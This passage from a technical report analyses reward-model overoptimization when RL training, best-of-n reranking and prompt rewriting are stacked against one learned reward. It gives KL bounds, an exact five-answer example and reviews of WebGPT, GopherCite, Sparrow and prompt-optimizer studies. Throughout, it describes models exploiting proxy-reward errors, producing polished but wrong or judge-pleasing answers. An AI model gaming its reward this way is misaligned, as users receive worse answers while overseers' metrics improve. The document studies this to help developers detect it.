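Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Late in each stage, the model reached weights where small changes affected the score less, and the proxy agreed better with the gold model there. Three of the four models they trained benefited from resets, and the fourth did about equally well without them. Repeated optimization against one reward model can therefore do better than the formula suggests.

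### A rewriter followed by a generator

A rewriter and a generator change different things, so their KL terms combine differently. Let $z$ be the rewritten question and $y$ the answer. The chain rule for KL divergence gives the distance of the pair $(z, y)$ from what the untuned system would produce:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z, y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{rewriter}) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{generator given } z)\big]$$

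There is no cross term here, because the generator's term compares the tuned and untuned generators on the same rewritten question. It averages this comparison over the questions that the tuned rewriter writes.

A developer can penalize the rewriter's term directly. The 2025 paper *Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* does this for a model that rewrites requests to an image generator, subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the tuned rewriter's prompts and a reference rewriter's. If a developer also penalizes the generator with the same coefficient β, the two penalties limit the combined distance of the rewriter and generator from their reference models.

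The total is only an upper limit on how far the answers move. Suppose the untuned rewriter adds "give a clear recommendation" to half of all questions, and the tuned one always adds it. Tuning then moves the rewriter by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the generator gives confident replies 50 percent of the time without the phrase and 90 percent with it, the overall share of confident replies rises from 70 to 90 percent, which is a move of only 0.12 nats in the answers.

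The upper limit is not useful for many rewriters. If the original system passes questions on unchanged, it has zero probability of producing any rewritten version, so the divergence is infinite. If a prompt search settles on one fixed instruction, the rewriter's term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference rewriter would write exactly that instruction. For an instruction of a sentence or two, that could be dozens of nats, however much or little the instruction changes the answers.

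Adding a reranker doesn't change the rewriter's term, but the other term must now compare the final answer with what the untuned generator would have written for the same rewritten question. The generator and the reranker both act on the answer, so their cross term returns.

### Training, selection and prompts reach different answers

Wahi compares training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt as three ways to change the same distribution of answers. Training can shift probability among answers in almost any pattern, but a given training run may not find the pattern that scores highest. Selection can return only what the generator samples, and best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely. Revising the prompt changes the probabilities of many answers at once, and although anyone can read the prompt, its effect is hard to predict. In one production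 system that Wahi describes, a prompt edit that adopted vocabulary that an automated judge scored well raised the judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

One guarantee covers all three methods. If the reward model's errors lie within a range of width $M$, moving the answers by $K$ nats changes the average error by at most $M\sqrt{K/2}$. The same bound holds for combinations if $K$ is measured from the original system to the final answers. The average error can never change by more than $M$, so the bound is uninformative from 2 nats upward. Best-of-16 alone moves the answers by 1.84 nats, so a combination can easily exceed 2 nats.

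The guarantee doesn't rank the methods, though. Wahi shows this with three equally likely answers, all worthless, and a proxy that overvalues one of them by one point, so the average error starts at a third of a point. One method moves 0.280 nats away from the overvalued answer, so its average error never exceeds that starting value. Another moves only 0.013 nats, but toward the overvalued answer, and its average error rises to 0.4.

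### An exact example with five answers

Wahi also gives a system with only five possible answers, which is small enough to calculate everything exactly.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Prompt feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2 |

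For the ibuprofen question, *a* might be a brush-off, *b* a partial answer and *c* the good answer. Reply *d* could be polished but wrong, and *e* polished but even more wrong, citing an invented guideline. The proxy ranks *a*, *b* and *c* correctly but overvalues *d* and *e*, the two rarest replies.

Wahi studied each method separately, so the combinations below are this report's own calculations. The rewriter (P) multiplies each probability by $e^{0.5f}$, where $f$ is the prompt feature, and the generator's training (G) multiplies it by $e^{5 \cdot \text{proxy}}$. The reranker (B) is best-of-8 and always comes last. Each step ends by rescaling the probabilities. P is only a convenient stand-in, and real prompts may not act like it.

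| Tuned components | Proxy reward | True reward | Share of answer *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.309 | 16% |
| P | 0.448 | 0.438 | 28% |
| G | 0.749 | 0.659 | 54% |
| B | 0.776 | 0.680 | 55% |
| P and G | 0.802 | 0.651 | 53% |
| P and B | 0.864 | 0.589 | 44% |
| G and B | 0.934 | 0.352 | 9% |
| P, G and B | 0.953 | 0.277 | 3% |

Each component helps on its own, but every pair does worse than the better of its two components, so all three pairs are cases of stacking. The drop is tiny for the rewriter and generator. When all three components are combined, the true reward falls below the untuned system's, even though the proxy reward more than triples. Each component alone mostly replaces *a* with better answers, but when they are combined, few cases of *a* are left, and the extra optimization replaces *c* with *d* and *e*.

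Eight candidates is the best number for this reranker alone, and the generator's training stops slightly short of its own best point. This setup is therefore close to the earlier case in which two components each stop at their peak. For that case, the model with normal scores predicted a combined gain of zero. The prediction roughly holds here even though the scores are far from normal. The combined gain is 0.044, compared with 0.371 for the reranker alone.

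When nothing else is tuned, the rewriter moves the answers by only 0.1 nats and raises the true reward by 0.13. In front of the reranker, the same rewriter lowers the true reward by 0.09. A developer who tested it without the reranker would have seen only the improvement and approved it.

The example also shows why Wahi warns that the KL bound for best-of-n holds only relative to the generator that the reranker samples from. Beirami and colleagues proved a bound that equals 1.20 nats for eight candidates. When the reranker selects from the tuned generator's candidates, the distribution of selected answers has a KL divergence of 1.05 nats from the tuned generator, which is within the bound, but 2.93 nats from the untuned one. This is more than the 2.0 nats obtained by adding 1.05 to the tuned generator's own divergence of 0.95 nats from the untuned one. The total can exceed the sum because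 KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

Generator training and reranking, which harm each other at high strength, help each other at low strength, even with these flawed scores. If training multiplies the generator's probabilities by only $e^{2 \cdot \text{proxy}}$, the true reward is 0.513. Best-of-2 reranking alone gives 0.477, and the two together give 0.643.

The effect of tuning also depends on which answer the proxy overvalues. Wahi repeated the single-method calculations with a proxy that overvalues *a*, the most common answer. All three methods then made the system worse than it was without tuning, and the prompt at its strongest setting lowered the true reward to 0.042.

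### What decides whether another component helps

For exponential weighting, there is an exact test. Differentiating the weighted averages shows what a little more weight on the proxy does to the answers the system now gives:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy}] = \mathrm{Var}(\text{proxy}), \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true}] = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{true}, \text{proxy})$$

Further optimization raises the true reward while better answers still tend to get higher proxy scores among the system's *current* answers, and lowers it once they tend to get lower ones. If the proxy scores hardly vary, neither reward can change much, and the result is saturation. In the five-answer example, the covariance between proxy and true reward is 0.103 at the start, 0.014 after the generator's training, and −0.005 once the rewriter is also active, at which point any further weight on the proxy lowers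 the true reward. The sign of the covariance predicts only the effect of small steps. After the generator's training alone, the covariance is still slightly positive, but best-of-8 is a large step and overshoots the point where the true reward peaks.

Tuning often makes a generator's answers more alike, which gives the reranker less variation to select from. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 answers scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so halving the standard deviation halves the reranker's gain in proxy reward. The simple model with normal scores doesn't include this effect because it treats tuning as exponential weighting, which leaves the standard deviation of normal scores unchanged.

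A smaller proxy gain can come with more harm. In the five-answer example, training the generator cuts the standard deviation of the proxy scores from 0.33 to 0.21. Before this training, best-of-8 raises the proxy reward by 0.476 and the true reward by 0.371. Afterward, it raises the proxy reward by only 0.185 and lowers the true reward by 0.307. A developer watching only the proxy could easily mistake this for saturation.

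How much diversity a generator loses depends partly on how it was trained. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes training a generator with best-of-n already in place, so that it learns to produce good sets of candidates instead of good single answers. Such a generator mixes more varied answers in with its best ones, and does so more as *n* grows. This gives the reranker more to choose from, but if the reward model is flawed, the added variety could also include more answers that exploit its flaws.

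**Noise with light tails.** Regressional Goodhart alone doesn't cause stacking. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, two components with strengths $s$ and $t$ raise the true reward by $(s+t)/2$, so it keeps rising as either component gets stronger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version for RL. If the true reward has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails, then weakening the KL penalty can raise the expected true reward to any level.

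**Errors with heavy tails.** When huge errors in the proxy reward are not so rare, a generator can raise that reward greatly while staying close to the original model and not improving at all. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000 points too high. Training that makes it appear 1 percent of the time raises the average score by 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero and the true reward stays no better than the original model's.

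A reranker alone is less exposed to such an error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\ln n$. Best-of-16 would return the one-in-a-million answer at most 16 times in a million. But if RL has already raised that answer's frequency to 1 percent, the reranker returns it about 15 percent of the time.

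It is uncertain whether real reward models have such errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on random strings of tokens and 16,000 replies from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the highest-scoring input 1 percent of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. This is evidence against a catastrophic exploit at low KL divergence in those models. It does not rule out ordinary stacking as in the five-answer example, where the errors depend on the answer and all the scores lie between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

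Tests on the untuned generator can also miss a flaw that matters later. Gui and colleagues give the rule that a flaw in a fraction δ of the top answers shows at around 1/δ candidates. Answer *e* starts at 0.5 percent, so it would become prominent at around 200 candidates. Training the generator raises its share to 4.6 percent, which lowers that number to about 22, and adding the rewriter lowers it to about 13. A reranker that passed a test with 32 candidates could therefore fail with the same number after either change.

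**Rewriters that avoid an exploit.** A rewriter can also cancel another component's exploit, because it can change the answers in ways other than favoring high scores. In an invented example, the rewriter adds an instruction to check for interactions with each type of blood pressure tablet. This changes the probabilities of the five answers to 0.3, 0.3, 0.395, 0.0045 and 0.0005, so the good answer *c* becomes much more common and the two overvalued ones become rare. With best-of-8 selection, the true reward rises from 0.680 to 0.872. The proxy reward rises from 0.776 to 0.799, so it goes from overestimating the true reward by 0.10 to underestimating it by 0.07.

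Whether the shared reward model favors this instruction over P depends on whether the reranker is in place during the prompt search. Without the reranker, this instruction gets a proxy reward of 0.456, narrowly ahead of P's 0.448, so the search would select it. With best-of-8 in place, P scores higher, at 0.864 to 0.799, because the reranker can exploit the extra cases of *d* and *e* that P produces. The search would then select P, which leaves the true reward at 0.589.

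## What happened when best-of-n was added to RL-trained models?

The simple theory predicts that a generator and a reranker, each tuned separately to its best point against the same reward model, will lose most of their gain when combined. In 2021 and 2022, researchers tried this combination in three question-answering systems and had people judge the answers. RL added almost nothing to reranking in OpenAI's WebGPT, gave mixed results in DeepMind's GopherCite, and helped in DeepMind's Sparrow.

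The question still matters for current products. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat models, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on techniques related to best-of-n, and those models have normally already been trained with RL.

Earlier work had treated best-of-n and RL as alternatives. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), human labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries similar in quality when their average proxy reward was the same. If both methods produce similar answers, a system that already uses one may gain little from adding the other.

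### RL added little to best-of-64

WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web with text commands, collecting quotations, and writing a response with references. Most of its questions come from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. They used the reward model both for RL with a KL penalty and to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers.

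At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's single answers 68 percent of the time, and the RL model's single answers to the imitation model's 58 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the RL comparison and applied best-of-n to both models, RL's advantage disappeared, so they left RL out of their final system.

RL lost almost all of its benefit when combined with best-of-64. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 58 percent preference for RL over the original model corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points, and the 68 percent preference for best-of-64 to 0.75 points. If the leads had added up, raters would have preferred the RL model with best-of-64 to the original model 75 percent of the time, and to best-of-64 without RL 58 percent of the time.

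Ordinary diminishing returns could explain some of this. The result looks like saturation, but the published comparison covers only human preference, so the proxy reward may still have risen. If it did, the extra optimization went into features that raters didn't value.

Nakano and colleagues suggest two causes. First, the generator and the reranker optimize the same reward model, which RL in particular can easily overoptimize. Second, RL reduces the generator's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out its choices are, so 64 samples cover fewer different answers. The experiment can't separate these causes.

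Some details favor the first explanation. The reward model's training data came mainly from the imitation model and from best-of-n, so that data included few answers like the RL model's. Best-of-64 therefore relies on poorly supported scores when it chooses among the RL model's answers. The researchers also trained a second reward model on separate data to stand in for human raters. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but they recommend it only for systems not trained with RL against a reward model. RL may therefore find errors that two reward models share, although the recommendation alone doesn't prove it.

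RL's separate gain may also have been small partly because the imitation model was carefully tuned. Adjusting that model's training length and sampling temperature closed much of the gap the researchers first saw between it and the RL model. Best-of-n had another advantage in this task, because each attempt could visit different websites and the reward model could compare what each one found.

### Mixed results in GopherCite

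GopherCite answers questions and supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022). They collected about 33,000 rated pairs of answers to train a smaller reward model, which they used for both RL and reranking. Raters judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation *supported* it.

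The results below are the percentages of answers that passed both tests, with 90 percent confidence intervals. Natural Questions consists mostly of factual questions with short answers, while ELI5 questions require explanations. "Supervised" refers to the generator before RL.

| Questions | Supervised, one answer | RL, one answer | Supervised, reranked | RL, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (115) | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 80.0 ± 6.1 (64 candidates) | 74.8 ± 6.7 (64 candidates) |
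| ELI5 (121) | 36.4 ± 7.2 | 46.3 ± 7.5 | 57.9 ± 7.4 (64 candidates) | 66.9 ± 7.0 (16 candidates) |

On Natural Questions, the combination did worse than reranking alone, as it would under stacking, but only by 5.2 points, or six questions out of 115. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 90 percent interval of about ±9 points around that difference, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Because both systems answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might be more precise.

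On Natural Questions, RL alone added 10.5 points and reranking alone added 29.6, but together they added 24.4. This is about 16 points less than the sum of the separate gains, so the interaction term is about −16. If the gains had simply added up, the final score would have been 90.5 percent, higher than the 83.5 percent that raters gave the dataset's own answers and evidence. A large shortfall was therefore likely even without any exploitation of the reward.

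On ELI5, combining RL with reranking beat reranking alone by 9 points, and the combined gain was within a point of the sum of the separate gains. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the RL model used 16 candidates and the supervised model 64. The researchers chose 16 because it had done best when they tested different numbers, which probably inflates the result. They also report that RL beat the supervised model on ELI5 at every number of candidates. But when each model had 64 candidates and raters compared its answers with highly rated Reddit answers, the raters preferred the RL model's answers 42.9 percent of the time and the supervised model's 41.7 percent (±7.4 points for both).

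Menick and colleagues offer two explanations for RL's weaker results on Natural Questions. RL had made the sampled answers less varied, and the RL training data contained a larger share of ELI5 questions. The second explanation would account for the difference between the datasets even if the reward model had no flaws.

The most direct sign of stacking is in the ELI5 ratings, where raters found the RL model's reranked answers plausible less often as the number of candidates grew. A lack of variety can't explain this by itself, because reranking more candidates would change nothing if they were all alike. For plausibility to fall, the highest-scoring answers must have been less plausible than the others.

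In one published example, GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside. It answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and gave a matching quotation. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible. Restating a quotation is an easy way to produce a supported answer, so a reward model that gives too much weight to support could favor such answers. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it shows only what exploiting the reward model might look like.

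The evidence for stacking is weak even here. With 121 questions, each answer moves the rate by 0.8 points, so a modest decline could be noise. The share of answers that were both plausible and supported also rose from 46.3 percent with one candidate to 66.9 percent with sixteen, so up to that point better support outweighed any loss of plausibility. The combination harmed one part of quality, but its overall rating was no lower than that of either method alone.

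The ratings are an imperfect estimate of the true reward. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 59.3 percent of the supervised and reranked system's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent were truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the slogan, and raters accepted the answer as supported. Raters using the same criteria also supplied the reward model's training data, so an exploit that fools them could raise both the proxy reward and measured quality.

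### Why Sparrow gained from both

Sparrow is a dialogue assistant that can search the web and must follow rules such as not offering financial advice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) compared prompted, supervised and RL-tuned versions of it, with and without reranking, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Raters preferred the answers of all three versions more often when reranking was added. The RL-tuned version with eight candidates did best overall, both in preference and in resisting attempts to make it break a rule. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of those attempts.

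The preference test used 200 opening messages. Its error bars look tighter than GopherCite's partly because they are 68 percent credible intervals, which are about 40 percent narrower than 90 percent intervals on the same data. The RL baseline already included some reranking, because the system chose between one answer written with search results and one written without. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of going from two candidates to eight, which is less than the full benefit of reranking.

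Several features of Sparrow could explain why the components worked together, and the experiment does not separate them.

One reward model predicts which answer people prefer, and another predicts whether the assistant has broken a given rule. RL and reranking both use these two models, so reranking doesn't check the tuned generator against a reward it wasn't trained on. But the two models detect different faults. Without reranking, RL for preference alone made raters like the answers much more but also increased rule-breaking. RL on both rewards reduced the rule-breaking. An answer that exploits an error in the preference model must also satisfy the rule model, which is harder unless both models make the same errors.

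The two reward models do seem to share some errors. RL did not make Sparrow harder to trick into breaking several of its rules, including the one against giving medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that the assistant often finds convincing search results on medical topics, and that many people who rated preferences had never worked with the rules and may have chosen answers that broke them. Such an assistant could answer a question about ibuprofen with a well-sourced personal recommendation that both reward models accept.

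**Different formulas.** The reranker combines the two models differently from RL. Its score for a candidate is

$$R = \sigma\big(R_{\text{pref}} - \overline{R}_{\text{pref}}\big)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule},i}\right)^{1/n}$$

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, $\overline{R}_{\text{pref}}$ is an average preference score, and $R_{\text{rule},i}$ is the estimated chance that the candidate follows rule $i$ out of $n$. RL instead adds the preference score to the average rule score, after putting the two on a common scale, and includes small rewards for valid and concise replies.

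The reranker's formula limits how far a high preference score can compensate for a broken rule. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a cautious answer has a preference score two points above average and a 95 percent chance of following each rule. Its reranking score is 0.88 × 0.95, or 0.84. A more appealing answer has a preference score four points above average, but only a 5 percent chance of following one of the rules and a 95 percent chance of following each of the others. Its preference factor rises to 0.98 but its rule factor falls to 0.84, so it scores 0.82 and ranks below the cautious answer. A reranker using only the preference score would have chosen it. When two candidates follow the rules equally well, the formula ranks them as the preference model does and repeats that model's errors.

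**Few but varied candidates.** Best-of-8 moves the answers at most 1.2 nats from the generator, compared with 3.2 nats for best-of-64, so it may stop before the harm begins. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that in an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues, best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, which is roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

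Sparrow's eight candidates also differ by design. Four answer without searching, and the other four each use a different search result, drawn from two queries. The reranker can therefore still choose whether to show evidence, and which, even if RL has made the generator's wording repetitive. GopherCite also spread its candidates over different documents, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Sparrow repeatedly collected ratings of its improved models and used them to update its reward models. Those reward models could therefore learn from answers that tuned generators produced, whereas WebGPT's had seen mostly answers from before RL. GopherCite also collected data in rounds, but its results were still mixed.

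### Lost variety with a correct scorer

RL's weak contribution in WebGPT and GopherCite could come from less varied candidates or from errors in the shared reward model. The first cause can be studied alone on tasks whose answers a program can check. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is the best one for best-of-n with any generator. If best-of-n with such a scorer does worse after RL, the candidates must have become worse.

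Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. RL can raise pass@1 and still lower pass@k for large $k$. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on one problem from 20 to 40 percent but lowers it on another from 2 to 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 11 to 20 percent. With 128 samples, the model almost always solves the first problem both before and after RL, but its chance of solving the second falls from 92 to 12 percent, so average pass@128 falls from 96 to 56 percent.

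The measured losses are smaller. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, rewarding it for the fraction of automated tests each program passed. Neither the reward nor the final evaluation used a learned model.

| Test set | Model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Before RL | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| CodeContests | After RL | 25.7% | 51.6% |
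| LiveCodeBench | Before RL | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | After RL | 26.8% | 49.3% |

The CodeContests test set has 276 problems, so the drop in pass@128 is about seven problems. The entropy of the model's outputs also fell sharply, which fits the explanation that RL had made some correct but unusual solutions very rare.

The loss depends on how long the model is trained and for what objective. Bagirov and colleagues also report *max@k*, the average of the highest reward among $k$ samples, which gives partial credit for programs that pass some of the tests. On LiveCodeBench, max@128 was 0.598 before RL, 0.586 after one pass through the training data, and 0.609 after four passes. On CodeContests, it stayed below its starting value of 0.710 in both cases. Training directly for max@k raised the CodeContests score to 0.718, so changing the objective can avoid ordinary RL's disadvantage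 at large sample counts.

Mathematics shows a similar pattern, even on the training questions. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared models during RL with untrained copies that drew the same total number of samples. The RL runs solved new questions faster at first, but they later became slower than the untrained copies and eventually had solved fewer questions in total.

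The models also gave fewer distinct answers to questions they had not yet solved. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of answers to the same question, so when every sampled answer is wrong, it gets no signal about which to favor. The loss of variety must therefore have spread from questions where the model was learning to repeat correct answers. RL can thus leave a reranker with less varied answers to choose from, even on questions where it has taught the model nothing useful.

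One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also did worse overall on test questions after 700 training steps than after 100. Song and colleagues call this overoptimization, but the reward came from checking answers against the correct one, so the decline didn't come from exploiting errors in a learned reward.

Opinion among practitioners has moved the same way. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) has a chapter on RL with checkable rewards titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The results above support the first claim better than the second, since max@k training slightly expanded what the coding model could solve within 128 attempts.

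### Lost variety with a learned scorer

RL against a learned reward model can reduce variety too. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much each post's summaries differed from one another. After RL, the summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether sentences contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference.

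A stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to its supervised starting point, as intended, but the summaries became worse and less varied. A developer therefore can't assume that a lightly tuned generator will give a reranker more varied candidates.

Best-of-16 on the supervised model also beat RL at summarizing, with GPT-4 judging in place of humans. On a set of general instructions, RL beat best-of-16. Kirk and colleagues suggest using supervised models when many samples will be reranked, as WebGPT's team had done. Their experiments compared RL with best-of-n but did not combine the two. They also found no meaningful loss of variety in early tests on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long replies.

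These findings make lost variety a plausible explanation for WebGPT and for GopherCite's result on Natural Questions. But the effects of lost variety differ from those of exploitation. With a correct scorer, adding candidates can never lower the chance of returning a good answer, because the good ones already found remain available. Lost variety only makes that chance rise more slowly and level off sooner. With a learned scorer, the chance can also fall, which is why the decline in plausibility on ELI5, though uncertain, is more informative than the larger shortfalls elsewhere.

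The proxy scores of the winning answers would help distinguish the causes, but the published tables give only the human ratings. If RL had simply left GopherCite with too little variety, its best-of-64 winners might well have had lower proxy scores than the supervised model's winners. Higher proxy scores together with lower human ratings would point to exploitation.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how overestimated scores also mislead rerankers for models that control robots. However, the scorers in that paper are not the reward used to train the robot's model.

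### Searching with what RL has learned

A system can also use the reward before an answer is complete. PPO trains a *value model* alongside the generator to predict, from an unfinished text, how much reward the finished text will receive. Developers usually discard the value model after training, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide the RL-tuned generator. Because the value model learned its predictions from the training reward, this method also applies the same reward twice.

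Their method is a tree search. Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), the system explores up to 50 promising continuations. It scores the partial texts with the value model and searches the high-scoring branches more. It then favors the next token the search visited most often. The researchers compared this with ordinary sampling from the same generator and with a version of best-of-n in which the value model picked the winner.

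In one task, the generator had to continue a negative text in a positive tone, or the reverse:

| Method | Positive tone achieved | Negative tone achieved |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| RL and best-of-50 | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RL and tree search | 86.7% | 91.1% |

The failure of best-of-50 is surprising, because if each sample had an independent 52 percent chance of success, a reliable scorer would almost always find a good one among 50. Either the value model ranked finished texts poorly, or the samples for a given prompt nearly all succeeded or nearly all failed. Tree search may avoid both problems, because it scores unfinished texts, which the value model was trained to score, and explores tokens the generator would seldom choose. The result therefore doesn't show how well best-of-50 would have worked with the original reward as its scorer.

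Human raters confirmed that the search improved the tone. When the target tone was positive, they found the search's text closer to it in 49 percent of comparisons and the RL-only text closer in 27 percent, and the rest were ties. For a negative tone, the figures were 47 and 29 percent. But the search's texts strayed more from the topic. For the positive tone, raters found them more relevant in 37 percent of comparisons and the RL-only texts more relevant in 44 percent. For the negative tone, the figures were 30 and 50 percent. Optimizing tone more strongly seems to have reduced relevance, which the reward did not measure.

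Liu and colleagues also trained the generators for four times as many PPO steps, but both still achieved the desired tone less often than the original generators did with tree search. The generator trained for a positive tone also became much less fluent. The search worked less well when it used the reward model instead of the value model, probably because the reward model had learned to judge complete texts.

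A test with chatbots is closer to the ibuprofen assistant because it used a reward model trained on human preferences between replies. Adding tree search to the RL-trained model raised the average proxy reward from 1.718 to 1.753 and gave a win rate with human raters 5 percentage points higher than RL alone. Both measures rose, so the combination did not cause stacking at this search strength. However, the proxy gain was small, and a stronger search could reach answers that the reward model overvalues.

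## What happens when prompts are optimized on top of tuned models?

Developers can optimize a tuned generator's prompts as well as rerank its answers. Several experiments have tried optimizing the prompts, mostly with good results. But no published experiment appears to have optimized prompts against the same learned reward model used to tune the generator with RL, and then measured both the proxy reward and the true reward. Existing studies use different rewards for the prompts and the generator, use a reward with few errors to exploit, or report only the proxy reward.

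### A rewriter in front of a tuned chat model

In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a rewriter that edits each request before a chat model reads it. They started with about 14,000 requests, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. ChatGPT compared the two answers and rewrote the request to elicit answers more like the preferred one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to produce such rewrites from the original requests alone.

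The researchers put this rewriter in front of Vicuna, an open chat model, after tuning Vicuna with PPO or with DPO (direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model). GPT-4 then compared the answers to the original and rewritten versions of 732 questions from four test sets. With the 7-billion-parameter PPO model, it chose the answer to the rewritten version 46.9 percent of the time and the answer to the original 32.1 percent, a lead of 14.8 points. The lead was 12.3 points with the 13-billion-parameter PPO model, and 12.8 and 11.2 points with the two DPO models.

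Those figures show what the rewriter adds to a tuned model. The table compares each version with the original Vicuna to show what tuning adds to the rewriter. It gives each version's lead in points as judged by GPT-4, with Claude's result in brackets.

| Vicuna size | Rewriter alone | PPO alone | PPO and rewriter | DPO alone | DPO and rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 18.5 (14.4) | 7.0 (3.8) | 15.2 (11.4) | 20.4 (10.8) | 29.1 (22.2) |
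| 13 billion | 13.1 (12.8) | 8.7 (7.6) | 17.0 (18.7) | 18.1 (9.4) | 32.9 (20.4) |

For the smaller model, both judges rated PPO with the rewriter slightly worse than the rewriter alone. This is consistent with stacking, but with so few questions, each lead has a 95 percent margin of error of seven or eight points, so the difference could easily be chance. DPO and the rewriter clearly worked well together. Cheng and colleagues describe the rewriter's benefit as independent of the benefit from tuning, which fits the larger DPO model better than the PPO models.

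The rewriter was trained without a reward model, but it could still share errors with the PPO reward model because its training data and the PPO training data came from the same four public preference datasets. Most of the rewriter's benefit seems to come from those preferences. When GPT-3.5 answered the questions, the trained rewriter gave a lead of 22.0 points, while asking GPT-3.5 to improve the requests gave a lead of 4.6. If annotators in those datasets tended to choose confident answers, both the rewriter and the reward model could have learned to favor them.

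The judges, GPT-4 and Claude, are partly independent of the training because PPO did not optimize for their verdicts, so an exploit specific to the PPO reward model would not necessarily work on them. But GPT-4 also supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets, which accounted for 5,000 of the 14,395 training examples, so the rewriter was trained partly on GPT-4's preferences. When Claude judged, the rewriter's lead over PPO alone shrank to 6.7 and 7.8 points, close to the margin of error.

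This kind of evaluation can show that the judge consistently prefers one system's answers across many questions, but not that the advice is correct or that the user wanted a longer answer. The rewriter often adds requests for explanations and extra detail, and the instructions to GPT-4 listed level of detail among the qualities to consider, although they also warned against favoring length. If the rewriter turned the ibuprofen question into a request for a full account of drug interactions, GPT-4 might prefer the result even if one of the interactions was wrong.

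Cheng and colleagues also ran the rewriter repeatedly on its own output. GPT-3.5's answers to the rewritten requests beat its answers to the originals by a margin that grew for four rounds and then dipped slightly. In one published example, the user asked what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. By the fifth round, the request was several sentences long and included a confused clause about preventing the Holocaust, which the user had never mentioned. The dip is too small to prove overoptimization, but the example shows how a rewriter can move away from what the user asked.

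### Tasks with known answers

Prompt optimization and weight training have shared a score more directly in tasks scored mostly against known answers. In *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) studied programs that call a language model one or more times, each with its own prompt. They optimized the prompts first, then froze them and trained the model's weights with mmGRPO, a version of GRPO for such programs. Both steps used the score of the program's final output.

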